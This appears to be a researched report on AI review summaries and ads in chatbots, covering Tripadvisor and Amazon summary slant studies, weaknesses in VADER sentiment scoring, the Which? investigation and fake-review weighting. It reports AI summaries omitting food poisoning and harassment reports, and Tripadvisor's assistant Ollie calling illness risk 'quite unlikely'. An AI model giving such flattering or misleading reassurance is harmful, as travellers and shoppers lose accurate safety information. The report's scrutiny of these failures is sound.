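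If the company sells only subscriptions, it offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, because a decent cheap plan would tempt higher-paying customers to downgrade. The table shows what changes when the company adds advertising, for one of Ji and colleagues' sets of values (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15).

| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | Ads | Usefulness of answers, compared with subscriptions only | Overall effect |
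|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full | Still none | No change |
| 25% to 55% | Full | Higher | Gain |
| 55% to 67% | Full | Lower | Gain, because they pay less |
| 67% to 85% | Some | Lower | Loss |
| Top 15% | None | Same | Loss, because they pay more |

People who see no ads lose because the plans below theirs have become worse. They are less tempted to downgrade, so the company can charge them more for the same service, about 5% more for the user who values quality most. In this example, users as a group lose about 17% of their total gain, but the company's extra profit is larger than their loss.

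The benefit to the lower half depends on λ. If λ were zero, better answers would bring in no extra advertising income. The company would still show these users ads, but it would have no reason to spend any of that income on serving them well.

A limit on advertising can help users or hurt them. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, where ads do more damage but also reward quality more, users as a group do best when ads are limited to about 78% of the full load, worse under a complete ban, and worse still with no limit. With the values in the table, a slight limit would hurt users as a group because it would cut the income that pays for service to the people just above the lowest 25%. A complete ban would help users as a group, but everyone between 25% and 67% would be worse off.

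Nobody has a good estimate of δ, which probably varies with the question. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a chatbot to include ads lowered its scores by roughly 2% on some benchmarks. That suggests ads do little harm to homework help, but a traveler to Mumbai who follows a sponsored recommendation pays about twice as much as necessary. The value of δ also affects which plans exist. In Ji and colleagues' model, the company puts ads in every plan if λ and *r* together exceed δ.

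The model leaves out competition, which might force a company to keep its middle plans useful or its ad-free plan cheaper.

### What the main assistants sell and promise

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the Free and Go plans see ads, while those on Plus and Pro don't. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. The ads had expanded to 89 countries by 21 October, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers so far. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or optimize their campaigns for results such as purchases.

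OpenAI promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that it labels ads and separates them visually from answers. This approach is closer to Xu and colleagues' design than to an auction for words. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply and another selects the ads. A language model reads the conversation and nominates candidate ads. OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of user trust, but it published no figures.

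A newer product does include sponsored text. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking on an ad. Because a business sponsors the agent, the promise about ChatGPT's own answers may offer little protection in these conversations. Someone could get impartial advice from ChatGPT and then, in the same app, talk to what is effectively a salesperson.

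Google brought ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and Maier and colleagues report that it had expanded them to eleven more countries by that December. Ji and colleagues report that Google chooses the ads using both the user's search and the text of the AI answer. The wording of an answer can therefore affect which ads Google can sell beside it, which is the weakness in keeping ads and answers separate. Ji and colleagues also report that Microsoft, like OpenAI, says sponsored content should not influence its assistant's answers.

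A promise that advertising won't influence answers would cover less at Amazon, whose shopping assistant launched under the name Rufus. Amazon could keep that promise and still gain when the assistant recommends Amazon's own brands or products whose sellers pay it a higher fee.

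## Do deployed summaries match the reviews beneath them?

Outsiders can't see the instructions a platform gives its summarizer, but they can compare a summary with the reviews it covers. These comparisons can reveal slant, a systematic difference between the impression summaries give and the impression their source reviews give, whatever the cause. On Tripadvisor, such comparisons suggest the AI summaries are more positive than the reviews. On Amazon, sellers complain that the summaries are more negative than the reviews.

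### Hotels in 21 American cities

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the AI summaries of 905 Tripadvisor hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. The hotels are in 21 major American cities, and the reviews date from November 2024 to October 2025. Quan and Shen collected the summaries in November 2025, so the reviews cover roughly the twelve months that Tripadvisor says its summaries draw on. The average hotel had 107 reviews and a rating of 4.3 out of 5.

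Quan and Shen scored every text with VADER, a free program that rates wording on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). A hotel's sentiment gap is the score of its summary minus the average score of its reviews. Summaries averaged 0.94 and reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23. If the gaps follow a bell curve, their average and spread imply that about nine summaries in ten scored above the average of their reviews. Quan and Shen found the same pattern in the most recent six months of data, and across cities and price levels.

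The gap was largest, up to 0.45, for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars, and shrank toward zero near 5 stars. It was also larger for hotels with few reviews. If these figures measure slant, Tripadvisor's summaries make mediocre hotels look much like good ones, especially where travelers have few reviews to go on.

Holtz, who discussed the paper at the Federal Trade Commission conference, objected that it seems to treat favorable slant as a general property of AI summaries. One dataset and one summarizer can't support that claim. GetYourGuide puts a criticism in every summary, for example, so its summaries might score quite differently. Holtz suggested repeating the comparison on sites such as Amazon and testing how the gap changes with different models and system prompts. (Holtz disclosed a paid part-time position at OpenAI and investments in several AI start-ups.)

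Holtz also asked whether the result would hold if sentiment were measured differently, which matters a great deal, though it appears in the slides as a "minor question".

### How VADER scores a long text

VADER has a dictionary of positive and negative words, each with a score. It adjusts these for neighboring words such as "not", adds them up, and converts the sum *s* into a final score of

*s* / √(*s*² + 15).

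The source code in NLTK, a programming library for analyzing language, contains this formula. The formula keeps every score between −1 and +1, but it makes the scores of long or enthusiastic texts bunch up near the ends of the scale. A sum of 4 gives 0.72, a sum of 11 gives 0.94 and a sum of 22 gives 0.98. Even the short sentence "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny", from VADER's *Python Code Example*, scores 0.83. VADER's *About the Scoring* recommends the final score as a measure "for a given sentence", but Quan and Shen applied it to whole summaries and reviews.

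Suppose three guests each write a short review in which the praise adds up to 6 and the complaints to −2. Each review has a sum of 4 and scores 0.72. Now paste the three together, without changing a word, and call the result a summary. The praise adds up to 18 and the complaints to −6, so the sum is 12 and the score is 0.95. The sentiment gap is 0.23, the same as Quan and Shen's, although the "summary" consists of the reviews themselves. (VADER's rules for words such as "but" could shift the figure slightly.)

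Real summaries don't string together complete reviews, and many hotel reviews are longer than the summary, but a similar problem arises when most guests are happy and a few are not. Say 85 of a hotel's 100 reviews score 0.95 and the other 15 score −0.65, for an average of 0.71. A summary has five sentences of praise, each worth 2.5, and one complaint worth −2. The complaint is one of six sentences, slightly more than the unhappy guests' share of the reviews, yet the summary's sum is 10.5 and its score is 0.94. The summary scores higher because it gets a single score, in which the praise outweighs the complaint, while the bad reviews are scored separately and pull down the average.

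The formula could also explain why mediocre hotels had the largest gaps. Suppose 60 of a hotel's 100 reviews score 0.95 and 40 score −0.65, so the average is 0.31. A proportionate summary, with six such sentences of praise and four complaints, has a sum of 7 and scores 0.88. The gap is 0.57 even though the summary isn't slanted. Reviews of hotels near five stars already score close to 1, which leaves little room for a gap. At the worst hotels, complaints outnumber praise, so a proportionate summary would have a negative score and the gap would shrink or reverse.

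The larger gaps at hotels with few reviews are harder to explain this way, because adding reviews with the same mix of opinions doesn't change the average score. These gaps are therefore better evidence of slant than the headline figure, though those hotels may differ in other ways, such as how much their guests write.

A gap of 0.23 on this measure could come from a fair summary, so it can't be read as the size of the slant. This doesn't show that Tripadvisor's summaries are fair. Quan and Shen list their reliance on VADER among the study's limitations.

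Comparing each summary with random excerpts from the hotel's reviews would remove the problem. A program could draw random sentences from the reviews until the excerpt had as many positive and negative words in total as the summary, score the excerpt as a single text, and repeat this a thousand times. A summary that scored higher than almost all of the excerpts would be more positive than its reviews for some reason other than length or averaging. A simpler check is to compare the share of praise. In the example of the three pasted reviews, praise makes up 18 of the 24 points in the summary and 6 of the 8 points in each review. Both shares are 75%, so the gap disappears.

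### Dangers that Tripadvisor's summaries left out

Even a well-designed score for tone wouldn't show which complaints a summary omitted. In an investigation published in July 2026, Which? compared Tripadvisor's summaries of particular hotels with recent guests' reviews.

| Hotel | What some guests reported | What Tripadvisor's summary contained |
|---|---|---|
| Riu Palace Santa Maria, Cape Verde | Food poisoning, raw chicken, birds in the buffet food | "Spotless" cleanliness, restaurants that earn "rave reviews" |
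| Garza Blanca, Cancun | Illness, including in a wedding party | "Immaculate cleanliness" |
| Occidental Caribe, Dominican Republic | A smell of sewage, no running water, illness in half of a 68-person wedding party | "Abundant" amenities, "inconsistent" cleanliness, "maintenance issues" |
| Kaia Coracesium, Turkey | Repeated sexual harassment by staff | "Friendly" service, with lapses "noted by a few" |
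| Britannia International, London | "Filthy" conditions and "horrendous" service | Guests who "often praise the clean rooms" |

The Riu Palace is the most serious case. In March, Which? counted 102 mentions of food poisoning in the hotel's reviews. Kate Pasola, who wrote about the investigation for the July/August 2026 issue of *Which? Travel*, notes that 102 mentions need not mean 102 sick guests. Guests posted 32 one- and two-star reviews between December 2025 and April 2026, and in 14 of them they said that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill. At least 412 people who say they became ill after staying there have joined a group legal action. RIU, which runs the hotel, says it follows the strictest international hygiene standards. A summary of reviews should reflect what guests reported, whether or not a court holds the hotel responsible.

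In the Turkish case, two guests had reported that a male employee followed their daughters to ask for their social media details. The summary reduced this to "lapses", and a reader would not guess the complaint from that word.

Which? doesn't say how it chose these five hotels or how many others it checked. It appears to have looked where it expected trouble, since the Riu Palace was facing legal action and Britannia has been the worst-rated chain in Which?'s hotel survey for more than ten years. Cases chosen this way can show that a failure happens, but not how often. Which? could have found these five whether Tripadvisor's software misses such reports at half of the hotels that have them or at one in a thousand. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list every hotel where, say, ten guests reported food poisoning in the past year, pick a random sample, and count how many of the summaries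 mention illness.

Which? also looked at Google's AI overviews of two of the hotels. The one for the Riu Palace included warnings of "potential for illness" and "outbreaks of illness", which shows that a short summary has room for them. The comparison is inexact because Google's overviews may draw on more than guest reviews. The one for the Britannia hotel included a remark that the chain often rates among the worst in the country, which is more likely to come from news coverage than from a guest's review.

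### How Tripadvisor replied

Tripadvisor said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the premise of the investigation and called the suggestion of danger unfounded. It argued that its summaries are snapshots, not replacements for reviews. Users can click to see the quotations behind each element, according to the company, and it has hidden no reviews. It also said that travelers have the common sense to check AI advice against its more than one billion reviews and other contributions.

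Rory Boland, the editor of *Which? Travel*, pointed out that Tripadvisor chose to put the summaries at the top of the page. A traveler who reads that a hotel is "spotless" has little reason to look for reports of food poisoning.

Tripadvisor told Pasola more about how the omissions arise. It said that the system doesn't deliberately give more weight to positive reviews or suppress particular comments. Because the system looks for the most common themes, problems that are "serious but relatively rare" may not appear, while a great location or a busy pool probably will. As in the heater example, such omissions can happen without anyone wanting to flatter, but Tripadvisor knows of the weakness and still has the system look for the most common themes.

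Tripadvisor's main safeguard is to remove summaries after warnings of incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault. The Riu Palace still had a summary, although Which? reports that one guest died this year and that there have been seven deaths since 2023. The rule depends on what travelers write on Tripadvisor, so a death that no review mentions wouldn't trigger it. Tripadvisor's examples don't include food poisoning or harassment, so reports of either could be too rare to become a theme in the summary and not serious enough to remove it.

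Tripadvisor's chat assistant, Ollie, made a more direct error. When Which? asked about the risk of food poisoning at the Riu Palace, Ollie replied that it was "quite unlikely" and that the resort had a strong reputation for hygiene. Tripadvisor said it is still developing Ollie and is looking into examples where the reviews Ollie used didn't match the intended hotel.

Pasola also quotes Tripadvisor's head of data and AI, Rahul Todkar, as saying that people who use AI features such as trip planning bring in two to three times more revenue. Tripadvisor later said that he was referring only to a separate itinerary tool during testing. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of a motive to slant summaries, because people who plan a trip in detail are probably more likely to book one.

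### Amazon sellers with the opposite complaint

Four months after Amazon launched its summaries, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s AI Product Reviews Seen Exaggerating Negative Feedback* (2023) reported that some of them described products inaccurately or overstated criticism. Bloomberg had checked dozens of summaries. It found them inconsistent in whether they highlighted critical feedback, according to The Star's republished version of the report, *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023).

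For example, the three-sentence summary for a board game rated 4.7 stars included the line "some customers have mixed opinions on ease of use", but only 1% of the game's reviews criticized ease of use, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The line could still be accurate in a narrow sense if, say, only 2% of reviewers mentioned ease of use and half of those complained. But a shopper would probably take it to mean that many buyers had struggled with the game.

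The same confusion may explain a complaint from Amazon's seller forum, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Amazon AI Reviews Promised Better Buyer Experience, Sellers Say It Hurts Business*. The seller of a cosmetic bag with 1,000 reviews and a rating of 4.7 found that Amazon had added a "fabric" label and marked it 100% negative. The seller protested that the entire bag is fabric and that hundreds of buyers had praised its quality. If Amazon's software filed that praise under "quality" and found the word "fabric" only in a couple of complaints, the label would be 100% negative even if the software had scored every review correctly. Showing the number of reviews behind each label would keep such a label from misleading shoppers.

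Products with few reviews are especially vulnerable to misleading summaries. In the forum thread *Urgent Need to Reevaluate AI Review Aggregation in "Customers Say" Section*, a seller argued that one or two negative comments can dominate the summary of a new product. If a product has eight reviews, a single complaint is an eighth of them. This appears to conflict with Quan and Shen's finding that Tripadvisor's summaries lean most positive where reviews are few. Both could be true, because the two companies use different rules and summaries based on few reviews are more prone to error in either direction.

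Amazon told Bloomberg that it had heard "very few concerns" about the feature and that its internal analysis showed an increase in sales, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon’s AI is Writing Misleading Product Reviews*. Overall sales could rise even if the sellers who complained lost sales, since a shopper who is put off one cosmetic bag may buy another.

The sellers' examples have the same limitation as those from Which?, but with the opposite bias. Sellers have reason to report summaries that are too harsh but not ones that are too kind, especially if their own fake reviews produced the kind ones. A summarizer that erred equally often in both directions would still produce plenty of examples for both angry sellers and a consumer group looking for hidden dangers.

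### Counting changes in both directions

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego counted errors in both directions, though not on a deployed system. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, six language models summarized news interviews and Amazon electronics reviews, taking the reviews one at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Using a single label avoids the arithmetic that causes trouble with VADER.

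The label changed in 26.42% of cases across the interviews and Amazon reviews, and in about 22% on average for the Amazon reviews alone. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes for the first four models. Its categories add up to the following shares of Amazon reviews.

| Model | Summary more positive than the review | Summary more negative than the review |
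|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

These models did not generally lean toward praise. Three of them made reviews more positive about as often as more negative, and Phi-3 Mini mostly toned down favorable reviews to neutral. But the errors affect good and bad reviews differently, because a review already labeled positive can only move down. If 70% of the reviews were positive, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have made 11% of those more negative and 26% of the others more positive. Errors at those rates would help bad products and hurt good ones.

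Some of the changes may be mistakes by the labeling model. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that when GPT-4o-mini predicted the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, it put 92% of them in the right category. If it mislabeled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries, and these errors were independent, the two labels would disagree in about 15% of cases even if no summary had changed anything. Three of the four models in the table have about that many changes in total. But a review that confuses the labeling model is likely to have a confusing summary too, so the errors are probably not independent, and mistakes alone would produce changes in fewer than 15% of cases.

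A changed label isn't always a distortion either. One reviewer called a Samsung tablet "fun" and "useful", then listed its faults and ended by returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary focused on the faults and included the return, so the label changed from neutral to negative. Many shoppers would consider that summary fair.

Alessa and colleagues also tested how much a changed summary affects buying decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper describes this as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

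The researchers deliberately chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. Each of the four models in the table did this to only about 4% of the Amazon reviews, so the experiment shows the effect of a serious error rather than of a typical summary. One of the peer reviewers pointed out that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, and that human summarizers might change a review's tone just as often.

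The models were old or small even then, and they summarized one long review at a time, whereas platforms summarize hundreds of short reviews together. Alessa and colleagues chose the 1,000 longest Amazon reviews that would fit the models' limits, typically well over a thousand words each. Newer models didn't necessarily do better. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers added later, changed the label of 27.8% and 26.5% of the Amazon reviews, more than any of the original four except Phi-3 Mini.

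The researchers also tried 18 fixes and found none that worked reliably. When they told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the sentiment, its rate on Amazon reviews rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%. The best method for that model lowered the original rate to 13.6%, a difference of nine reviews in a thousand, which could easily be chance. That method makes the model less likely to choose negative words, so a shopping site that adopted it to keep summaries faithful would also make it harder for the model to express complaints.

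## Does the slant come from the owner's aims or from the software?

Alessa and colleagues tested language models with no sales at stake, and the models still changed the tone of about a fifth of the Amazon reviews they summarized. So when a booking site's summaries make its hotels sound better than the reviews do, the owner's desire for more bookings is only one possible cause. The language model may tend to produce praise. Or the summarizing method may keep the themes that many guests mention and drop the rest, which can remove most complaints when most guests are happy.

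Economists distinguish between giving a program the wrong goal and failing to achieve a suitable one. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, give the example of commercial software meant to predict patients' health. Its designers had optimized it to predict the cost of care, and it produced racial disparities. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved that problem. Other programs have a suitable goal but learn from unrepresentative data. For example, a hiring program may have data only on people an employer has already chosen.

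*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) distinguishes biased objectives from biased predictions. An owner who asks for summaries that increase sales gives the software a biased objective. A model that leans toward praise even when told to be neutral makes biased predictions. A rule that keeps only common themes is a less obvious case of a biased objective. The owner may have chosen it only to save readers' time, but the slant still comes from the request, because the software does what the owner asked.

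Some errors benefit nobody. For example, The Star reported that Amazon's summary of reviews for an inversion table, which people use to ease back pain, praised the "sturdiness, adjustability and pain relief of the desk".

Cowgill and Tucker expect firms to reduce many biases for the sake of profit, since an employer that misjudges applicants ends up with worse staff. The argument is weaker for review summaries, because the buyer bears most of the loss when a platform misjudges a blender.

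### How a hazard falls below the threshold

Suppose 300 people have reviewed a child's high chair, and 6 of them report that the harness came undone. A summarizer that mentions only themes found in at least 5% of reviews, or 15 in this case, leaves the harness out. It would also leave out a squeaky wheel reported in 6 reviews, because the rule doesn't consider how serious a problem is.

Collecting more reviews doesn't help. If 60 of 3,000 reviews report the harness, that is still 2%, and the threshold has risen to 150 reports. The hazard is more likely to appear in the summary when there is less evidence for it. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of reporting the harness, a chair with 40 reviews has about a 19% chance of getting the two reports it needs, while a chair with 300 reviews has about a 0.1% chance of getting the 15 it needs.

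Weighting reports by severity would change the result, but someone would have to choose the weights. If a failed harness counted 50 times as much as a squeaky wheel, the six harness reports would outweigh the squeaks even if every other review mentioned one.

The same threshold can hide the complaints in mixed reviews. Suppose 60 of the 300 reviewers are unhappy, but they complain about ten different faults, six people for each. No fault reaches 15 mentions, so the summary leaves them all out. If the 240 happy reviewers mostly mention the same few merits, such as looks and easy cleaning, the summary contains only praise, although one reviewer in five was disappointed. The rule has no built-in preference for praise, since it also drops merits that few people mention, but it favors whichever side's reviewers repeat the same points.

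### Why fake reviews carry extra weight

Paid reviewers repeat themselves a lot, according to Zhai and Ching. Someone who has used a coffee grinder for a month can describe their own kitchen and beans, while a paid reviewer falls back on general merits such as quality and value. Sellers also ask for long reviews, so each one covers more of those merits.

Amazon's software looks for keywords that many reviews share, then scores sentiment only in the reviews that mention them. A fake review is therefore more likely to count, and one that mentions three keywords counts three times, rather than once as it would in a plain average of star ratings.

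The public version of Zhai and Ching's paper, dated 31 January 2026, is preliminary. They first checked the mechanism on archived Amazon reviews. They counted a five-star review as fake if earlier researchers had identified the seller as a buyer of reviews and other researchers had identified the reviewer as fake. These reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 40 for genuine five-star reviews, and were more similar to one another. A standard clustering program found a shared theme in 50% of the fake reviews, 44% of the genuine five-star reviews and 42% of all genuine reviews.

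At those rates, fake reviews would get modest extra weight. If they were 30% of a product's reviews, they would be 34% of the reviews that share a theme. When Zhai and Ching repeated the analysis with different software for comparing texts, 67% of fake five-star reviews and 65% of genuine ones shared a theme, a smaller gap that could easily be due to chance.

They then collected data on 16,921 products from Amazon's search results on 29 September 2025. They couldn't tell which products had fake reviews, so they used three proxies. Amazon very rarely manipulates reviews of goods that it sells itself, so those products, about 30% of the sample, should have fewer fakes. Products should have more fakes if RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, gave them a C or worse, or if earlier researchers had identified their sellers as buying reviews.

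Amazon shows how many reviews mention each keyword. Zhai and Ching scored each summary paragraph by having GPT-4.1 predict, on the star-rating scale, the quality a shopper would perceive after reading it. They compared the tone of summaries for products on the same search results page, controlling for category and rating. To study sales, they used difference-in-differences to compare Amazon's sales ranks from 2022 to 2024, before and after summaries launched in August 2023.

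| Measure | Sold by Amazon (fewer fakes expected) | Graded C or worse (more fakes expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword mentions per 100 reviews | 33, against 45 for other products | 74, against 40 for other products |
| Tone of the summary paragraph | 0.07 stars lower | 0.11 stars higher |
| Sales rank after the launch | About 10% worse | About 20% better |

The products that earlier researchers identified also had more positive summaries than their ratings would predict. But the differences in tone in the table are small, about a tenth of a star.

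### How far to trust the proxies

Products that Amazon sells differ from others in more ways than their share of fake reviews. Amazon chooses what to stock and probably favors established brands, whose buyers may write about them differently. This could also explain the gap in tone. Zhai and Ching's best answer to this objection is to compare products by price. Sellers usually refund paid reviewers, so faking reviews costs far more for a $200 product than for a $20 one. If fake reviews cause the gap, it should vanish among expensive products, and it did above about $100.

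That result supports their explanation but does not prove it. Above $100, Amazon's goods and their rivals may both come mostly from established brands, which would also close the gap. The price check also no longer compared products within the same page of search results.

The RateBud proxy has a different weakness. About 70% of the products in the suspicious group had a C, which RateBud defines as "good". The results were similar for the 569 products with lower grades, which eases that concern. But RateBud bases its grades partly on the text of the reviews and the distribution of ratings. If it lowers a product's grade when the reviews sound alike, the grading method itself would produce part of the link between low grades and shared themes.

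The sales result is the least secure. Zhai and Ching chose products that appeared prominently in search results two years after the launch, so their sample left out products that had failed in the meantime. The credibility grades also date from then. A seller who started buying reviews in late 2023 could have risen in the rankings and earned a low grade even if Amazon had never written a summary. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the launch, but sellers could still have changed their behavior afterward.

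Amazon's own listings had less flattering summaries than other sellers' listings, which suggests that Amazon was not trying to favor its own products. But Amazon may not earn more from those products than from the fees on other sellers' goods, so this is evidence only against the crude strategy of steering shoppers to Amazon's own listings.

The estimates also imply that GPT-4.1 gave the summary of a typical 4.4-star product a score of 4.2. A second scoring program gave it 3.6. The two programs disagree too much to establish that Amazon's summaries are harsher than its ratings, but neither found the summaries generally more favorable than the ratings. Comparisons between groups of products are more reliable, because a program that scores every summary too low does so for both groups.

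### What a model does with and without instructions

Evidence on whether the models themselves slant summaries is mixed. In Alessa and colleagues' tests, when a summary changed the tone of an Amazon review, it most often made a positive review neutral. The models also relied too much on the start of a review. In 5% to 8% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the opening third than to the middle. When a reviewer starts with praise and mentions a fault later, the summary could therefore be too favorable even if the model has no preference for praise.

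Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, found a slight lean in the other direction. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for 56,593 Tripadvisor reviews from 2002 to 2012, using only each guest's ratings and details of the hotel. With a neutral prompt, the replacements were slightly more positive and less negative than the guests' reviews. In a sample of 1,000, an emotion classifier found 22 dominant emotions in the guests' reviews and only 9 in the model's, mostly admiration. Writing a review from ratings is a different task from summarizing one, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one.

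Ziv and colleagues then simulated a platform that chooses the tone. They added one instruction to the prompt, asking for an encouraging, constructive or critical review, and trained a hotel recommender on each resulting set of texts.

| Text used to train the recommender | Typical error in predicting a guest's rating, in stars |
|---|---|
| None | 1.154 |
| AI reviews, neutral | 1.052 |
| AI reviews, critical | 1.038 |
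| AI reviews, constructive | 1.037 |
| AI reviews, encouraging | 1.030 |
| Guests' own reviews | 1.014 |

The choice of tone also changed which hotels were recommended first. The top ten averaged 3.76 stars in official class with neutral text and between 3.78 and 3.80 with the other tones. These differences are small and come from a simulation in which no traveler saw the texts. All three tones improved accuracy, so the experiment gives a platform little reason to prefer flattery.

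It is better evidence of how much an owner controls. A short instruction changed what the text emphasized and also affected the recommendations, while the ratings behind the text stayed the same.

### Tests that would separate the causes

Whether Tripadvisor or any other platform has asked for praise remains unknown. Outsiders could narrow down the possibilities by comparing summaries in different ways.

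| Test | Result that suggests a commercial aim | Result that suggests the software | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same reviews to neutral models | The platform's summary is more favorable than theirs | Their summaries lean the same way | Only in part, on single reviews |
| Compare platforms with and without commissions | More slant where the platform earns commission | Similar slant on both | Apparently not, beyond a few examples |
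| Compare slant before and after a fee change | Slant rises with the fee | Slant stays the same | Apparently not |

The test with neutral models needs a measure of slant that doesn't depend on the length of the text, and *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) provides one. Its human judges compared summaries with lists of the distinct positive and negative opinions in the reviews. A summary leans positive if it covers a larger share of the positive opinions than of the negative ones. For example, if the reviews contain 20 positive opinions and 10 negative ones, a summary with four positive and two negative opinions is balanced because it covers 20% of each. A summary with five positive opinions and one negative opinion leans positive because it covers 25% of the positive opinions but only 10% of the negative ones.

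The researcher should vary the method as well as the model. Suppose a platform's summaries cover 10% of the distinct complaints, while a neutral model covers 25% when given every review and 12% when given only the five most common themes. Dropping the rare themes would then account for 13 points of the 15-point difference, and the platform's instructions or its model would account for the other two.

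A simpler check is to compare how summaries treat rare praise and equally rare complaints. If 2% of guests mention a rooftop view and 2% mention food poisoning, a rule based only on frequency should drop both. If a platform's summaries regularly include the view but omit the food poisoning, something other than frequency must be affecting what they include.

It is harder to find the source of a slant by comparing platforms. Google Maps and Booking.com summarize many of the same hotels, but they use different software and different guests' reviews. A researcher could account for the different reviews by comparing each summary with the reviews it was based on, but any remaining difference in slant between the platforms might come from the software. With only a handful of large platforms to compare, the difference could also be a coincidence.

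A fee change makes it easier to tell whether a slant comes from the owner's aims or from the software. When a hotel joins Booking.com's Preferred Partner Program, it starts paying a higher commission while the platform stays the same. A researcher could save the hotel's reviews and summary before and after it joins, then compare the changes with those at similar hotels that didn't join. If the reviews had barely changed but the summary had become more positive, payment would be a plausible reason. If neither had changed, Booking.com would probably not be favoring individual hotels that pay more, but it could still be flattering every hotel. A change in commission across a whole country would test that.

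Tests can show that a 5% threshold removes the complaints, but not why the owner chose 5%. Only the owner's records would show whether it chose that threshold because it led to the most sales.

### Is leaving a flaw in place different from designing it?

A platform may discover that an unintended flaw in its summaries raises sales, and decide to leave it. Buyers are no better off than if the platform had designed the flaw. The platform may be less to blame, though, because it may have reasons besides profit for not fixing it. A fix might be expensive, for example, or cause worse errors elsewhere. This excuse weakens as the fix gets cheaper and the platform becomes more certain of the harm.

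Three days after Amazon launched its AI review summaries, Brett Hollenbeck, one of Gandhi's co-authors, predicted in Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions?* (2023) that they would "immediately" become a target for sellers to manipulate. Amazon said its models would analyze "thousands of data points" to keep fake reviews out of the summaries, according to O'Sullivan's *Amazon's New AI Tool Will Change the Way We Read Reviews* (2023).

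That flaw is hard to fix. Zhai and Ching argue that making the current software more accurate would only increase the bias, presumably because it would find the fake reviews' shared themes more reliably. It is also unclear that Amazon profits from the flaw, since it collects a fee whether a sale goes to an honest seller or a dishonest one. The case that the flaw is deliberate is therefore weak.

The case for blaming the owner's aims is stronger for rare hazards. Tripadvisor knows that its summaries can miss them, and it already removes summaries after warnings of the most serious incidents. Extending that rule to clusters of food poisoning looks fairly cheap, although a competitor's false reports could then lead to an honest hotel losing its summary. If a site knows of the problem, can fix it cheaply and still earns commission on bookings that a warning would prevent, it is choosing the outcome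 much as if it had designed the summaries to miss these hazards.

A firm can also create slant through the way it corrects errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 summaries, 50 are too negative and 50 are too positive. Sellers complain about the overly negative ones and get 20 of them corrected, while nobody reports the overly positive ones. That leaves 50 summaries that are too positive and 30 that are too negative, even though the software's errors were balanced and every correction was justified. Amazon's practice of replacing highlights that it finds inaccurate could have this effect unless its staff also look for undeserved praise.

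Blaming firms only for flaws they know about would give them a reason not to look. Cowgill and Tucker raise a similar concern about hiring, where a firm that fears penalties for measurable bias may return to human decisions, which are harder to inspect. They recommend regulating outcomes instead of the technology. By that standard, a shopping site would be responsible for omitting the faulty harness whether it planned the omission, tolerated it or never checked for it.

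## What do summaries do to sales, satisfaction and later reviews?

Cowgill and Tucker recommend regulating outcomes, which requires knowing what effects summaries have. When a site puts an AI summary above its reviews, people generally buy more. Researchers disagree about whether buyers are more satisfied, and about whether they later write more reviews or fewer.

### Sales on Trip.com and Amazon

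In a field experiment on Trip.com, an international booking site, AI summaries raised the purchase rate, according to Wang, Tong and Dong's *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (2025). Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels.

Travelers could benefit from reading less about each hotel and considering more hotels. Someone with 40 minutes can spend ten minutes reading reviews for each of four hotels, or two minutes on each of 20. The best of 20 should suit them better than the best of four, as long as the summaries help them tell the hotels apart. If every summary is positive about the location and the staff, looking at 16 more hotels adds little.

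Travelers responded best to summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read, and orders rose most when a summary added to the reviews instead of repeating them. This suggests that flattering the hotel is not the main way summaries increase orders. But this evidence is weaker than the experiment's main result, because hotels with objective summaries may also be better hotels.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, tracked 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024. About 40% of the products received a summary, and the study used difference-in-differences to compare them with the rest. Its main estimate is that a summary raised a product's sales by about 16%. The estimate was about 13% when the comparison included only products that were similar to begin with.

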